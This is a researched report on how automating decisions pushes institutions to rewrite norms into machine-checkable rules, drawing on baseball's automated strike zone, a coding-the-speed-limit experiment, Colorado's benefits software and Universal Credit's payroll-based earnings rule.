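# Institutional drift toward rules that machines can enforce easily

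## The claim, its terms and how to test it

When an organisation hands decisions to software, someone has to specify exactly what the software should check for. A phrase that an official used to interpret becomes a threshold, a code or a field in a database. Sometimes the organisation then rewrites its policy, or a legislature rewrites the law, to fit what the software can handle. Researchers in law, public administration and computing have studied parts of this process in tax offices, benefits agencies, banks and social media companies. The process also bears on gradual disempowerment, a newer argument about AI that people could lose influence over their institutions as human participation is replaced in many small steps, without a sudden takeover.

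Baseball's strike zone is a small example. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls a strike if the ball passed through this imaginary region over home plate. The official rules for 2026, quoted in Defector's *What Is A Strike* (2026), set the top of the zone at the midpoint between the batter's shoulders and the top of the uniform pants, and the bottom at the hollow beneath the kneecap. The umpire judges both from the batter's stance. That season, Major League Baseball also introduced the Automated Ball-Strike system, which tracks the ball and lets players appeal an umpire's call. The system uses a different zone, which the league's announcement, *MLB announces ABS Challenge System coming to the Major Leagues*, describes as a flat rectangle in the middle of the plate, 17 inches wide, with its top at 53.5% of the batter's height and its bottom at 27%. Testers measure each player before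 the season, so crouching no longer gives a batter a smaller zone.

In this report, "drift toward enforceability" means a change in a norm's text, definitions or practice that makes the norm easier for a machine to apply, and that happens because a machine will apply it. The general claim is that organisations which automate decisions tend to change their norms in this way. The causal condition is the most important part of the definition and the hardest to show. The claim has four parts, and any of them could be false while the others are true. The first is that programmers alter existing rules when they turn them into code. The second is that officials redefine facts to fit the data they have, the third is that legislators draft new rules with the computer in mind, and the fourth is that these changes last. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary software and statistical scores, which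 are far simpler than current AI.

### Rules, standards and the price of each

A rule fixes in advance which facts decide a case. "No driving over 30 miles per hour" is a rule because only the driver's speed matters. A standard, such as a law against driving too fast for the conditions, leaves whoever decides the case to judge which facts matter and how much. Those facts may include rain, traffic, the state of the tyres and children on the pavement.

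Discretion is the room that an official, lender or moderator has to weigh circumstances the written norm does not settle. A police officer enforcing a rule to drive carefully has a lot of discretion. An officer enforcing a 30 limit with a radar gun has little, but can still wave a driver on. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what the organisation cares about. Speed is an imperfect proxy for danger. Lawyers would call the 30 limit over-inclusive because it forbids driving at 34 on an empty, dry road at dawn, which endangers nobody. They would also call it under-inclusive because it allows driving at 28 on ice outside a school.

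The usual account in legal economics of when to use rules and when to use standards comes from *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), which distinguishes them by when someone decides what the law requires. With a rule, the lawmaker decides before anyone acts, by finding out which speeds are dangerous on which roads. With a standard, a court or an officer decides afterwards, case by case. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write. Standards take more work to apply, and also to follow, because a driver can read "30" off a sign but has to guess what a magistrate will consider careful.

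Let F be the extra cost of writing the rule, s the cost of deciding one case under the standard, and r the cost of deciding it under the rule. Over n cases the rule is cheaper when n × (s − r) > F. Suppose, with invented figures, that a case costs 50 euros to decide under a standard and 30 under a rule. An agency with a million cases a year saves 20 million by having the rule. Now suppose software can apply the rule at 1 euro a case. The standard still needs a person and still costs 50, so the yearly saving rises to 49 million, less whatever the software cost to build. Automation has more than doubled the saving from having a rule, but the agency gets it only on the work it has put in rule form, and any standard left in the procedure becomes an expensive exception. The inequality omits the harm from wrong decisions, which falls largely on the driver at dawn and the children by the icy road.

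*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a book on fairness and machine learning, points out that the older kind of software, with rules written by hand, forces an institution to settle every relevant criterion beforehand. People can then supply only evidence that the program has a field for. In the chapter's example, an assessor was deciding whether a sick person qualified for a state-funded carer. The form asked about foot problems, and the assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee.

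Some legal scholars expect computing to have the opposite effect. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett predict that lawmakers will state a broad goal and machines will translate it into a vast catalogue of specific commands, called micro-directives. A driver, for example, would be told the right speed for the current road and weather, which would combine the certainty of a rule with the fit of a standard. *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, an essay in Law & Liberty, argues that better legal search and prediction make standards more attractive by reducing uncertainty, their main drawback. Both arguments assume machines that can work out how a standard applies in a given case. Speed cameras and payroll databases cannot do that. Language models might be able to, so the cost argument for drift is strongest for the systems that most agencies installed before such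 models existed.

### Earlier versions of the idea

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott argued that a central government can tax, conscript or plan only when its population and territory are simple enough to read from an office, a condition he called "legibility". His best-known example is German forestry in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Foresters began by counting only the timber a forest would yield. They then cleared mixed woodland and planted single species in rows, until the forest resembled their tables. The first crop did well, but later ones did badly because the undergrowth and dead wood left out of the tables had been feeding the soil. In this account, administrators change the thing they record until it fits the record. They did this with paper and surveyors, so Scott's history supports the general pattern but weakens any claim that computers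 are its source.

Philip Agre's *Surveillance and capture* (1994) argues that systems designers reorganise an activity so that a computer can track it as it happens, and that people who worry about computers and privacy miss this because they usually picture a watcher. Analysts break the work into basic units and set out the permitted ways of combining them. Managers then require staff to work in those units, equipment records each one, and the organisation uses the records to audit and redesign the job. A courier who must scan a parcel at each handover is doing a slightly different job from one who just delivers it, and a favour for a customer becomes hard to justify if it has no scan code. Agre's *Changing Places* (2001) describes the same model as a reconstruction of traditional systems analysis. The point extends to norms, because if an activity has to take a recordable form, rules about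 it will tend to refer to the recorded units.

Two "laws" from the 1970s describe how measures become unreliable when people use them to make decisions. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more it invites corruption and distorts the activity it tracks, as when schools drill pupils for the test. Drivers similarly brake for a speed camera and speed up once they are past it. In both laws, the people being measured adapt while the goal stays the same, so an observer can still tell that the measure no longer tracks it. In drift toward enforceability, the organisation changes the stated goal, as when the authorities stop asking for careful driving and declare that the duty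 is to stay under 30. The measure can then no longer be judged a failure, because nobody states the goal it used to stand for.

The closest precedent for the claim is a 2002 article by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis on Dutch public agencies, which *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) updates. *Automated Discretion* starts from Michael Lipsky's term "street-level bureaucracy", for services in which front-line staff have too little time and loose instructions, and so make much of the policy themselves. Dutch benefit and grant offices worked this way into the 1980s, which did not always serve the public well. For example, women students received smaller grants because officials assumed they could sew their own clothes. As computers took over the calculations, staff became "screen-level" bureaucrats, who typed in forms and checked the results. Their remaining discretion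 lay in how they read the forms and what they entered.

In the "system-level" bureaucracy that followed, most cases never reach an official. Software decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014, and it decides about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. Discretion has moved to the people who design the system and choose its data, and they do not see individual cases. The programs do arithmetic on data from other agencies and would not usually be called AI. Zouridis and colleagues also observe that "the law is adapted" where the system needs it, and that agencies harmonise their legal concepts so that one can reuse another's data. The rest of this subject builds on that observation, but they make it almost in passing, and their case studies document the flow of data far more closely than any amendment to a statute.

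### Practice, text and meaning

A norm can drift in its application, in its wording or in people's understanding of it, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others. The law against careless driving is again an example. If a police force buys cameras that generate so many speeding cases that officers stop bringing careless-driving ones, that is drift in practice, where software changes the rule that is actually applied but the written rule stays the same. If parliament then repeals the careless-driving offence because cameras cannot detect it, that is drift in text. If drivers come to believe that careful driving just means driving below the limit, that is drift in meaning, whether or not the statute has changed.

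Drift in practice is probably the easiest kind to overlook. Dutch law, for instance, allows an agency to correct a mistake retroactively, but Zouridis and colleagues found systems in which officials could not delete a decision once the software had stored it as a code, and could only attach a note that it was wrong. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* describes eCAT, a program in which American examiners write up their reasoning on disability claims. Reasoning that the program does not offer never enters the record, and a court reviewing the case cannot tell that the software, not the examiner's judgment, kept it out.

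Drift in the text of rules leaves better evidence, because legislatures publish what they pass and often say why. For example, the earnings rule in Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, refers to what employers report through the payroll system. Denmark has a programme for drafting new laws that computers can administer.

The strike zone is an example of a rule whose practice and meaning change while its wording stays the same. FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking. Here's How* (2026) compared the pitches that umpires called through April 25 in 2025 and in 2026, and defined the zone as the area in which a pitch had at least an even chance of being called a strike. For a six-foot batter, the zone shrank from roughly 454 square inches to 439, with a 95% interval for the reduction of 8 to 22 square inches. Restoring every challenged call to the umpire's original decision hardly changed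 the result, so the challenges themselves explain very little of the shrinkage. Umpires had begun to call a smaller zone on their own, presumably because a machine could now overrule them in front of the crowd.

As for meaning, Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026) explains why the site, which grades umpires, switched to the machine's zone. It argues that if that zone can overturn an umpire, it is "the operative definition of a strike". Baseball Savant (2026), the league's data site, also draws the height-based zone for all games from 2026 on. A fan who looks up a pitch today sees the machine's rectangle, and would have to read the rulebook to learn that its definition is different.

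### Three questions, and the other possible causes

The same three questions apply to each case in the following sections. Did the norm change? Did it move toward what the machine can measure or process? Did the machine cause the move?

A test for change needs a baseline, and the written rule is often the wrong one. Baseball already had several strike zones before the automated system arrived. The MLB Players Association's *ABS Challenge Strike Zone Comparison* sets them side by side. The rulebook described a three-dimensional region. The league graded umpires against a different zone, which started from the belt buckle and allowed an inch of tolerance at top and bottom. The zone umpires called was closer to an oval, and it grew or shrank with the count of balls and strikes. Someone who compared the machine only with the rulebook would mistake a long-standing gap between text and practice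 for a new one.

The direction of change matters because norms change all the time for reasons unrelated to measurement, and some changes make them harder for machines to enforce. A new hardship exception in a benefit scheme is one example. If such exceptions are as common as simplifications, there is no drift toward enforceability.

To show that automation caused a change, we need to estimate whether the organisation would have made the same change, in the same form, if people had gone on applying the norm. A statement by the drafters that the computer needed the change is useful evidence, but they may also say this to avoid defending the decision. The timing of the change is evidence too. Comparison with a similar organisation that did not automate is stronger evidence, but such comparisons are rare. At least four causes other than automation can produce the same simplification.

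Lack of money is the most obvious alternative explanation for simpler rules. According to *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), American agencies without adequate resources have adopted automation since the turn of the millennium for several reasons, notably to contain costs. Such an agency might well have simplified its rules anyway so that fewer clerks could apply them. In that case, automation was one of several ways to save money, and the rules would have become simpler without it.

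Equal treatment is a more respectable motive and an equally strong rival explanation. Discretion lets two officials treat identical people differently, and *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes bureaucratic rules as a defence against this. Zouridis and colleagues worry about hard cases, but they think automation made the large Dutch agencies fairer as well as faster. Reformers have also pursued consistency without planning to use machines. The US federal sentencing guidelines, which took effect in 1987, gave judges a grid of offence levels and criminal histories to stop similar offenders from receiving very different sentences.

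Politicians may simply want a stricter norm. In 1986 Congress set a five-year minimum sentence for possessing five grams of crack cocaine with intent to distribute. A machine could easily apply that weight threshold, but machines played no part in the decision to adopt it. A government that wants fewer people on a benefit has a similar reason to replace "unable to work" with a points score, whether a person or a machine adds up the points.

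Finally, large organisations multiply rigid rules even without automation. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) draws on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Parisian clerical agency and a French state monopoly in the middle of the last century. Managers there wrote impersonal rules for everything to remove uncertainty, and when the rules failed they enforced them more strictly. Discretion survived where the rules did not reach. In the monopoly's factories, maintenance workers held it because only they could repair the machines and no rule could predict a breakdown. If rules become more rigid in an automated agency, a test of the claim therefore has to check whether this would have happened without automation.

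The strike zone gives a mixed result on these questions. The norm changed, and height suits a machine better than stance does, since a tester can record height once while stance varies from pitch to pitch. But ease of enforcement does not seem to explain the zone's flat shape, because the league could track the ball well enough for a solid zone and tried one. In 2024, when the tracking was by one account "good to a 100th of an inch", The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Robot umpire challenge system could be tested next spring training* (2024) reported little desire to have the machine call the zone that the rulebook defines. Baseball America's *Following the Rules* found that whenever the league tried to match that definition in testing, the result frustrated batters, pitchers, umpires and fans. The broadcaster KTVZ reported that the league preferred a flat zone at mid-plate because it meant fewer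 pitches that "feel wrong to people", such as a curving ball that clips the back edge. Player feedback also shaped the height. WBHM's *MLB will allow players to challenge balls and strikes starting in 2026* recounts that officials lowered the top of the zone after players found it taller than they expected. Officials later raised it part of the way back.

So human taste set many of the numbers, but the machine still prompted the change, in a way that the cost argument does not predict. Umpires had never enforced the book's definition to the letter, so nobody had to fix it until a device could enforce it that strictly. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a scholarly study of the system, similarly concludes that the usual accounts do not fully explain how the league arrived at its zone. In those accounts, engineers translate a fuzzy norm into code or pursue perfect enforcement of an exact one. The causal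 question must therefore cover norms that an organisation rewrites because strict application made them intolerable, as well as those it rewrites because a machine could not measure what they required.

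## How coding a rule changes it while the text stays the same

Major League Baseball published its new strike zone, but when a benefits office or traffic department codes a rule, the change is usually in the program, where few people outside the project will read it. Practice can start to drift long before anyone proposes to amend a law. Nearly all of these systems are ordinary hand-written software.

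### From a sentence to a program

Suppose a city wants a program that enforces a 30 mph limit using speed data from cars. A programmer or analyst first has to decide what the rule prohibits. "No driving over 30" doesn't specify how to count offences. If a driver exceeds the limit, drops below it at a bend and then exceeds it again, that could count as one offence or two. An officer with a radar gun rarely had to settle this, since the gun gave one reading and the officer wrote one ticket.

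The program then needs inputs, such as a speed, a position and a map of speed limits. Whoever picks them also decides which circumstances the program can take into account. If the data contain only speed and place, no later code can make an exception for a driver who was taking a bleeding passenger to hospital. Often nobody on the project can choose the inputs freely, because a sensor manufacturer or another agency settled the data format years earlier.

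Thresholds and rounding also decide cases. Suppose the speed limit is 30 mph, or 48.28 km/h, and the car reports its speed in km/h, rounded to the nearest whole number. A reading of 48 passes and a reading of 49 earns a ticket, so the limit in force becomes 48.5 km/h, or about 30.1 mph. If the car drops the decimals instead, the driver can reach about 30.4 mph. These differences are tiny, but someone also has to choose a tolerance, and that choice can matter a lot. Red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, according to *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015).

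Exceptions tend to cost the most to implement. A team can write code for an exception, send the case to a person, or leave the exception out. It can write code only if some data shows that the exception applies. A list of number plates will do for ambulances, but the exception then covers the listed vehicles even when they aren't responding to an emergency, and it misses an emergency in a private car. A manager with a deadline will sensibly start with the common cases and leave the rare ones for a second release, which may never get funding.

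Finally, the team tests the program by running cases through it and comparing the output with the right answers. If the programmer who misread the rule also supplies those answers, the program passes despite the error. Some teams barely test at all. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which government contractors often left testing out of their proposals so that they could bid lower.

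The legislature takes no part in this unless someone goes back and asks it. Digital Government Hub lists state policy as one of several things that shape the systems American states use to decide who qualifies for benefits, along with funding, the make-up of the project team, vendor contracts and the state's existing old technology.

### Fifty-two programmers and one commute

Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues ran almost exactly this exercise in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They took speed data from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius on an hour-long commute and built a matching file of speed limits by hand. They gave both to 52 third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. Each student worked alone and had two weeks to write a program that would count the violations and issue mock tickets.

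The students worked under three sets of instructions. One group had to implement "the letter of the law", another its intent, and the third also received a written specification. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked this specification for accuracy, and that the researchers explained it to the students aloud.

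According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the programs all processed the same drive but issued anywhere from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

A simple example shows how reasonable people could reach such different results. Suppose a sensor takes one reading a second, and the car is over the limit for 90 seconds, under it for five and over it again for 60. A program that tickets every reading above the limit issues 150 tickets. One that treats each unbroken stretch as an offence issues two, and one that allows a single ticket per journey issues one. A program with a 5 mph tolerance issues none if the car was never more than 4 mph over the limit. If the sensor took ten readings a second, the first program would issue 1,500 tickets for the same driving. The speed limit gives no basis for choosing among these counts, because its drafters never expected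 a continuous record of anyone's speed.

The students who followed the letter of the law were often surprised that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. According to Ars Technica, officers usually let drivers exceed the limit by 5 or 10 mph, so the enforced limit had long been higher than the written one. A program that compares speed with the number on the sign removes that tolerance. Hartzog and colleagues later argued that legislatures wrote such laws with "implicit assumptions of leniency and discretion". During the drive, the Prius went over the limit on hilly roads even with its cruise control set exactly at the limit, so a strict program would punish drivers for something they could hardly have prevented.

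The group with the specification produced results that varied less, but still varied. This is encouraging because an agency can narrow programmers' choices by writing those choices down and having a lawyer check them. But the specification is then a second, more detailed speeding law, whose drafters made the decisions the legislature had left open.

The students had no supervisor, no budget and no real drivers. The variation in their tickets is good evidence that translating a rule into code involves substantive choices. It is much weaker evidence of drift toward enforceability, because that would require the choices to favor rules that machines can enforce easily.

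### Adding a lawyer to the team

Two common remedies for bad translations are to automate only clear laws and to put a lawyer on the team. Escher and colleagues tested both. They gave fifteen teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code with both precise and vague provisions. Each team had to build a tool that tells members of the public how the law applies to the circumstances they enter. Nine teams had only one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. The researchers recorded more than 100 hours of screens and conversation.

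Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice, typically by presenting the law as stricter than it is. This happened even on teams with a legal expert. The researchers attribute this to differences in training. Computer scientists learn to reason within a fixed set of rules and set aside whatever lies outside it, while lawyers learn to weigh the surrounding circumstances, and the partners had no good way to reconcile these approaches. The participants did not notice the errors, and the computer scientists in particular were overconfident in their tools.

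So these mistakes lean toward strictness. A strict reading is often easier to code, because a vague phrase such as "reasonable" has to become a number or a yes-or-no question before the program can use it. But strict rules aren't always easier to enforce, since a lenient cut-off is just as easy to program as a harsh one. The results from fifteen student teams working on one statute can't show whether the mistakes favored strictness itself or ease of enforcement. Escher and colleagues argue that much real legal software is built under similar conditions, with short timelines and developers who aren't trained in both law and programming.

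### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

Colorado had the same problem statewide. In September 2004 it launched the Colorado Benefits Management System, which works out who qualifies for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance, mainly for people on low incomes) and other aid. The law professor Danielle Citron reported in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules in the system by April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. Another made caseworkers ask food stamp applicants whether they were "beggars". Escher and colleagues, who cite Citron, point out that the word does not appear in any legal text or supplementary guidance.

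Citron argued that the programmers had in effect made new policy. American agencies normally have to announce a proposed rule and take public comments before adopting it. Colorado's programmers did neither, because no rule had changed on paper.

The 900 incorrect rules show that translation into code can go wrong on a large scale, but only one of the two examples fits the claim that rules drift toward what machines can enforce easily. The cancer rule fits fairly well, since one set of limits for everybody is simpler to program than separate terms for one group of patients. The beggar question doesn't, because it made caseworkers collect an extra fact that the law didn't require. Some of the 900 were presumably plain slips. *The Automated Administrative State* reaches a similar view of American benefits software in general, and attributes the erroneous rules more often to mistake or inattention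 than to design.

### What Universal Credit cannot represent

The most detailed study of a modern system is *You reap what you code* (Mears and Howes, 2023), by the Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity. It examines Universal Credit, the country's first benefit designed to be digital from the start. Most people claim and manage the benefit through an online account, and software does part of the calculation. The charity began its research in 2020 and interviewed 28 claimants and 13 welfare rights advisers. It also made about 50 freedom of information requests for training materials and data from the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefit, and reviewed cases from a bank of problems that advisers and members of the public had reported. These cases can show what kinds of problems occur and whether they recur, but not how common they are.

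Families provide the clearest example. Universal Credit includes an amount for each child, and officials have to verify each child's details. If they have verified two of a family's three children but the third child's paperwork is delayed, the regulations entitle the family to the amounts for the first two. The software instead paid nothing for any of the children until officials had verified all three. This added a condition for payment, although nobody had amended the regulations. In New Start's *Digital Universal Credit system denying claimants support, research shows*, the charity's Sophie Howes attributes the refusal to pay for all three to "a bureaucratic delay in the paperwork for one child".

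The regulations also allow a person to claim up to a month before they start to qualify, which could help someone who is about to leave prison. Mears and Howes found that the digital system could not accept such a claim. The provision is still law, but claimants have nowhere to enter the date.

A third problem arose because someone coded one half of a rule and left out the other. People who care for a disabled person may receive a separate benefit called carer's allowance. The department counts it as income and automatically reduces their Universal Credit. Carers are also entitled to an addition to their Universal Credit, called the carer element. But when the allowance began after the Universal Credit award, the system did not add the element unless the claimant reported being a carer, as Mears explains in a summary article also called *You reap what you code*. The department already had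 the information it needed to add the element, but used it only for the deduction. One adviser called the arrangement "ludicrous". A technical limit does not explain the omission, because a program that can use a record to reduce a payment can also use it to increase one.

Mears traces unlawful decisions in Universal Credit to four sources. Some design choices produce the wrong answer whenever a certain situation comes up. In other places, the structure of the software doesn't match the structure of the legislation. Some design features lead staff into repeated errors, and sometimes staff get the law wrong for reasons unrelated to the software. The first two sources matter most for drift in practice. Additional elements, exemptions and exceptions are the parts of a rule that take the most work to code, and Mears concludes that the problems are more likely to affect people who qualify for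 them, including carers and people with disabilities or health conditions.

### The objection that these are bugs

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that any norm has drifted, arguing that a programmer's mistake no more changes a rule than a typing error in a tax form changes the tax code. Mears lends this view some support, judging many of the breaches to be unintended, none to be inevitable, and some of the remedies to be fairly cheap.

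Faithful coding also seems possible where a government makes enough effort. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a programming language that researchers designed for the French tax code. It aims to reproduce the law's structure, "section by section, clause by clause", so that a lawyer can compare the code with the law. Tax law is unusually precise, so the example doesn't easily extend to a phrase like "unfit for work". But a rule about paying for each verified child is also precise, and a program could have followed it.

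The sceptic is right about much of the evidence. Colorado's beggar question is a bug, and the missing carer element probably is too. If all the errors were of this kind, they would show no consistent direction, and programmers would gradually remove them.

It matters which errors programmers remove. Child Poverty Action Group's earlier report, *Universal credit and access to justice* (2021), credited the department with practical solutions to certain problems, including "untidy tenancies", in which a person named on the lease has moved out and the remaining tenant has to cover the rent. Other problems, which seemed to need bigger changes to the computer system, were still unresolved.

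That pattern can produce drift even if errors arise at random. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system makes 100 errors. Fifty need only a corrected line of code, and the other 50 arise because the law draws a distinction that the system can't record. If the department fixes 45 of the first kind and 10 of the second, 45 errors remain, and 40 of them erase a legal distinction. This can happen without bad faith or any intention to simplify the rule. The rule in force ends up closer to what the machine can process because changing the machine is expensive, which is enough to meet the causal condition in the definition of drift toward enforceability. The evidence that repairs follow this pattern is thin. It comes mainly from one charity's experience with one department, and nobody seems to have counted repaired and unrepaired errors by type.

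### When staff treat the screen as the rule

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished shared habits from rules. People may share a habit, such as going to the cinema on Saturdays, without thinking any worse of someone who stays at home. They share a rule when they treat departures from it as faults that justify criticism. By this test, a coding error begins as a regularity in the computer's output. It becomes something like a rule when officials defend the output as correct and treat the claimant's objection as the mistake.

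Advisers described this happening in Universal Credit. A claimant who disagrees with a decision must usually ask the department to reconsider it before appealing to a tribunal. The online account had no button for this, so most people asked in the journal they also used to rearrange appointments. Mears found that officials often informally refused these requests, commonly because they believed the original decision was right. One adviser described the usual reply as "We are right, you're wrong." Only the claimants' side gave interviews about these exchanges, and some of the officials may well have been right. But an official who checks an award against the same screen that produced it will find that they match, and people often defer to machines anyway.

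Courts can force a change, as the Court of Appeal did over paydays in the Johnson case, but only if a dispute reaches them. Several features of Universal Credit made that less likely. When the department corrected an award, the new payment statement overwrote the old one, so the claimant could no longer compare them. The statements and guidance did not list elements or exemptions that the system hadn't recognised as applying, and people rarely challenge the absence of something they have never heard of. The notices also left out that a person with a reason for the delay can ask for reconsideration after the usual one-month deadline. The written regulations were still available, but claimants had to know to look for them.

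Staff may also have little chance to look for differences between the coded rule and its text. In Colorado, a county worker could have to go through 80 screens for a single moderately complex application, copying data by hand from one to another, according to Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). A worker in that position learns the job from the screens. The state repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 because of errors in processing food stamps, so it had both financial and legal reasons to improve its processing.

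Colorado still uses the system, according to Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025). The consulting firm Deloitte has been responsible for its programming since 2018, at a cost of $30 million to $50 million a year. A 2023 state audit found problems in 90% of the notices it sampled, some of which broke the state's Medicaid rules. The news site ArcaMax reports that the auditors blamed "flaws in system design" for incorrect dates in the notices. These faults may not be the ones Citron found, and Colorado may have corrected most of the 900. State law requires a redesigned service to replace the existing technology by July 2028, nearly 24 years after the system's launch. In a complaint about Texas's benefits software, the advocacy group Upturn (2024) alleges that Deloitte had known for several years of similar accuracy problems in other states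 and had done nothing meaningful to prevent them in Texas.

Newer systems may skip the translation steps. Ho, Martin and colleagues mention an understaffed state agency that claims its AI "taught itself" all the state's eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog in a month. If such a system learns from past decisions, no programmer reads the statute or chooses the thresholds, and an auditor has no line of code to compare with the law. Any error that staff had come to treat as the rule would be in the training data, not marked as an error.

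## Welfare benefits: income redefined as what payroll data show

Most of the Universal Credit errors that the Child Poverty Action Group collected did not change the regulations. The benefit's rule on earnings differs because ministers wrote the data source into the regulation itself. Similar changes in Australia, France and the United States allow a comparison of how far payroll records have shaped the legal meaning of income, and why. All of these systems combine data feeds with fixed formulas, and none needs machine learning.

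A means-tested benefit pays less as a person's income rises, so its rules must define which payments count as income and when they count. The timing is often harder to settle. A school cook's wage for work done in March may be due on Sunday 1 April but reach the bank on Friday 30 March. If the benefit is assessed by calendar month, the choice of date decides whether the wage counts as income for March or April. *Timing it right or timing it wrong* (Millar and Whiteford, 2020), which compares the British and Australian systems, describes such benefits as especially difficult to design when earnings go up and down.

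Before Universal Credit, Britain tried other ways of assessing income. Under Working Families' Tax Credit, introduced in 1999, claimants filled in a form forecasting their earnings for the year ahead. According to Griffiths, in *Universal Credit and Automated Decision Making*, this produced large overpayments. From 2003 the tax authority compared awards with actual earnings at the end of each year. This reduced the errors, but families could still find they owed money they had already spent.

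Meanwhile, employers were reporting wages to the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, through Real Time Information. A benefits agency that reuses those reports doesn't need claimants to fill in a form or a clerk to read it. But the reports are mainly for collecting tax, so they are organized around payments. If a benefit rule depends on the hours behind a payment, or on the month a payment was for, the agency may need other evidence. The easiest definition of income to administer is therefore whatever the employer reported in the period.

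### Regulations 54 and 61

The Universal Credit Regulations come close to defining income as what payroll data show. Regulation 54 bases a person's earned income in each monthly "assessment period" on "the actual amounts received in that period". For employees whose employers use the reporting system, Regulation 61 bases earnings on the reports that reach the Department for Work and Pensions during that period. If no report arrives, the department treats earnings from that job as nil. Officials can depart from these rules when a report looks wrong or seems to have gone missing.

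The first version of regulation 61, from 2013, appears in the Upper Tribunal's *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023). That version already treated wages as received in the period when the department received the employer's report. But if an employer failed to report, the claimant had to supply the figures. Ministers replaced the regulation in 2014, and by 2020 a month without a report counted as a month without earnings, unless an official suspected a reporting failure. The regulation thus came to rely more on employers' reports even after the benefit had begun.

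Small details in these definitions now affect a large part of the population. Resolution Foundation (2026) estimated that 8.5 million working-age adults and 6.5 million children, just over half of all British children, would live in households on Universal Credit by April 2026.

### Two paydays in one month

The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) describes the case of Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady. The school spread her wages evenly over the year and paid her £472 on the last working day of each month. She claimed Universal Credit on 31 August 2017. Assessment periods start on the date of the claim, so each of hers began on the last day of a month.

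When the last day of the month was a working day, her pay arrived on the first day of an assessment period. But 31 March 2018 was a Saturday and the day before was Good Friday, so her March pay came on Thursday 29 March. It fell in the same assessment period as her pay from 28 February, and the next period had no payday.

Universal Credit lets working parents earn a set amount, called the work allowance, before it starts to reduce their award. In 2020 the allowance was £292 a month for a single parent who also received help with housing costs. Each pound earned above it cut the award by 63p. At those rates, two months of Johnson's wages affected the award as follows.

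| Paydays | Deduction in first month | Deduction in second month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each month | (£472 − £292) × 63% = £113.40 | £113.40 | £226.80 |
| Two, then none | (£944 − £292) × 63% = £410.76 | £0 | £410.76 |

The difference is £183.96, which is 63% of the £292 allowance. Johnson lost the use of one allowance because she had no earnings to set it against in one of the months. Her wage doesn't affect the size of the loss, as long as it is above the allowance and the award stays above zero. With wage w, allowance a and taper t, the deductions are 2t(w − a) over two normal months and t(2w − a) when both wages fall in one month, so the difference is ta.

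In 2018 the allowance was only £192, so each clash cost about £121. Johnson's pay dates clashed four times that year, for a total loss of about £484, which is close to the £500 or so she told the court she was losing. Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, gives a yearly loss of £1,168 at 2020 rates, but that is the full value of four allowances. The cash loss would be 63% of that, or about £736.

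The swings also made budgeting very hard. Johnson's award was about £480 for a period in which she was paid twice and over £900 for one in which she was not paid. Another claimant, Claire Woods, refused a promotion because receiving the higher salary twice in one period would have left her with no award. She later took a secretarial job at a livestock auction that was willing to pay her in the first week of the month.

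For someone on a higher wage, the same clash could bring a gain. If a claimant has a maximum award of £950, the same £292 allowance and a wage of £1,800, one month's pay is just enough to reduce the award to nothing. When two paydays fall in one month, the claimant gets nothing for that month and the full £950 for the next. The Social Security Advisory Committee's *Minutes of the meeting held on 7 October 2020* (2020) record that officials acknowledged this possibility when the committee, which examines benefit regulations, asked who might lose from a correction. The payroll rule was easy to automate but not consistently strict, because its effect depended on a date unrelated to need.

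### Clear inputs and an irrational result

The department defended the rule by arguing that its computer system, which calculates awards for millions of people every month, needs inputs it can use without anyone judging which month a wage belongs to. Automation saved administrative costs and let the department adjust awards quickly when earnings changed. Its witnesses estimated that a new calculator would cost at least £7.35 million, and one put the cost of a complete rebuild in the hundreds of millions. The alternative was to correct cases by hand, which would have taken about an hour and a half each, or roughly 127,500 hours for the 85,000 or so claimants who may have had the problem.

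Regulation 54 requires a calculation "based on" the amounts received. In 2019 the High Court interpreted those words as allowing an adjustment when two months' wages arrived together. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading, partly because, as Lady Justice Rose reasoned, ministers had designed the rule so that a computer program could apply it, and a court could consider that purpose when interpreting the words.

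Automation thus affected how the court read the rule as well as how ministers had drafted it. The court removed most of the flexibility that the High Court had found in the phrase. Rose also objected that the High Court's reading gave no guidance on bonuses, commissions or a builder's lump-sum payment, all of which may cover work done in several months. Officials would have had to decide each case without knowing when an adjustment was due, a problem that would arise even if the benefit were run on paper.

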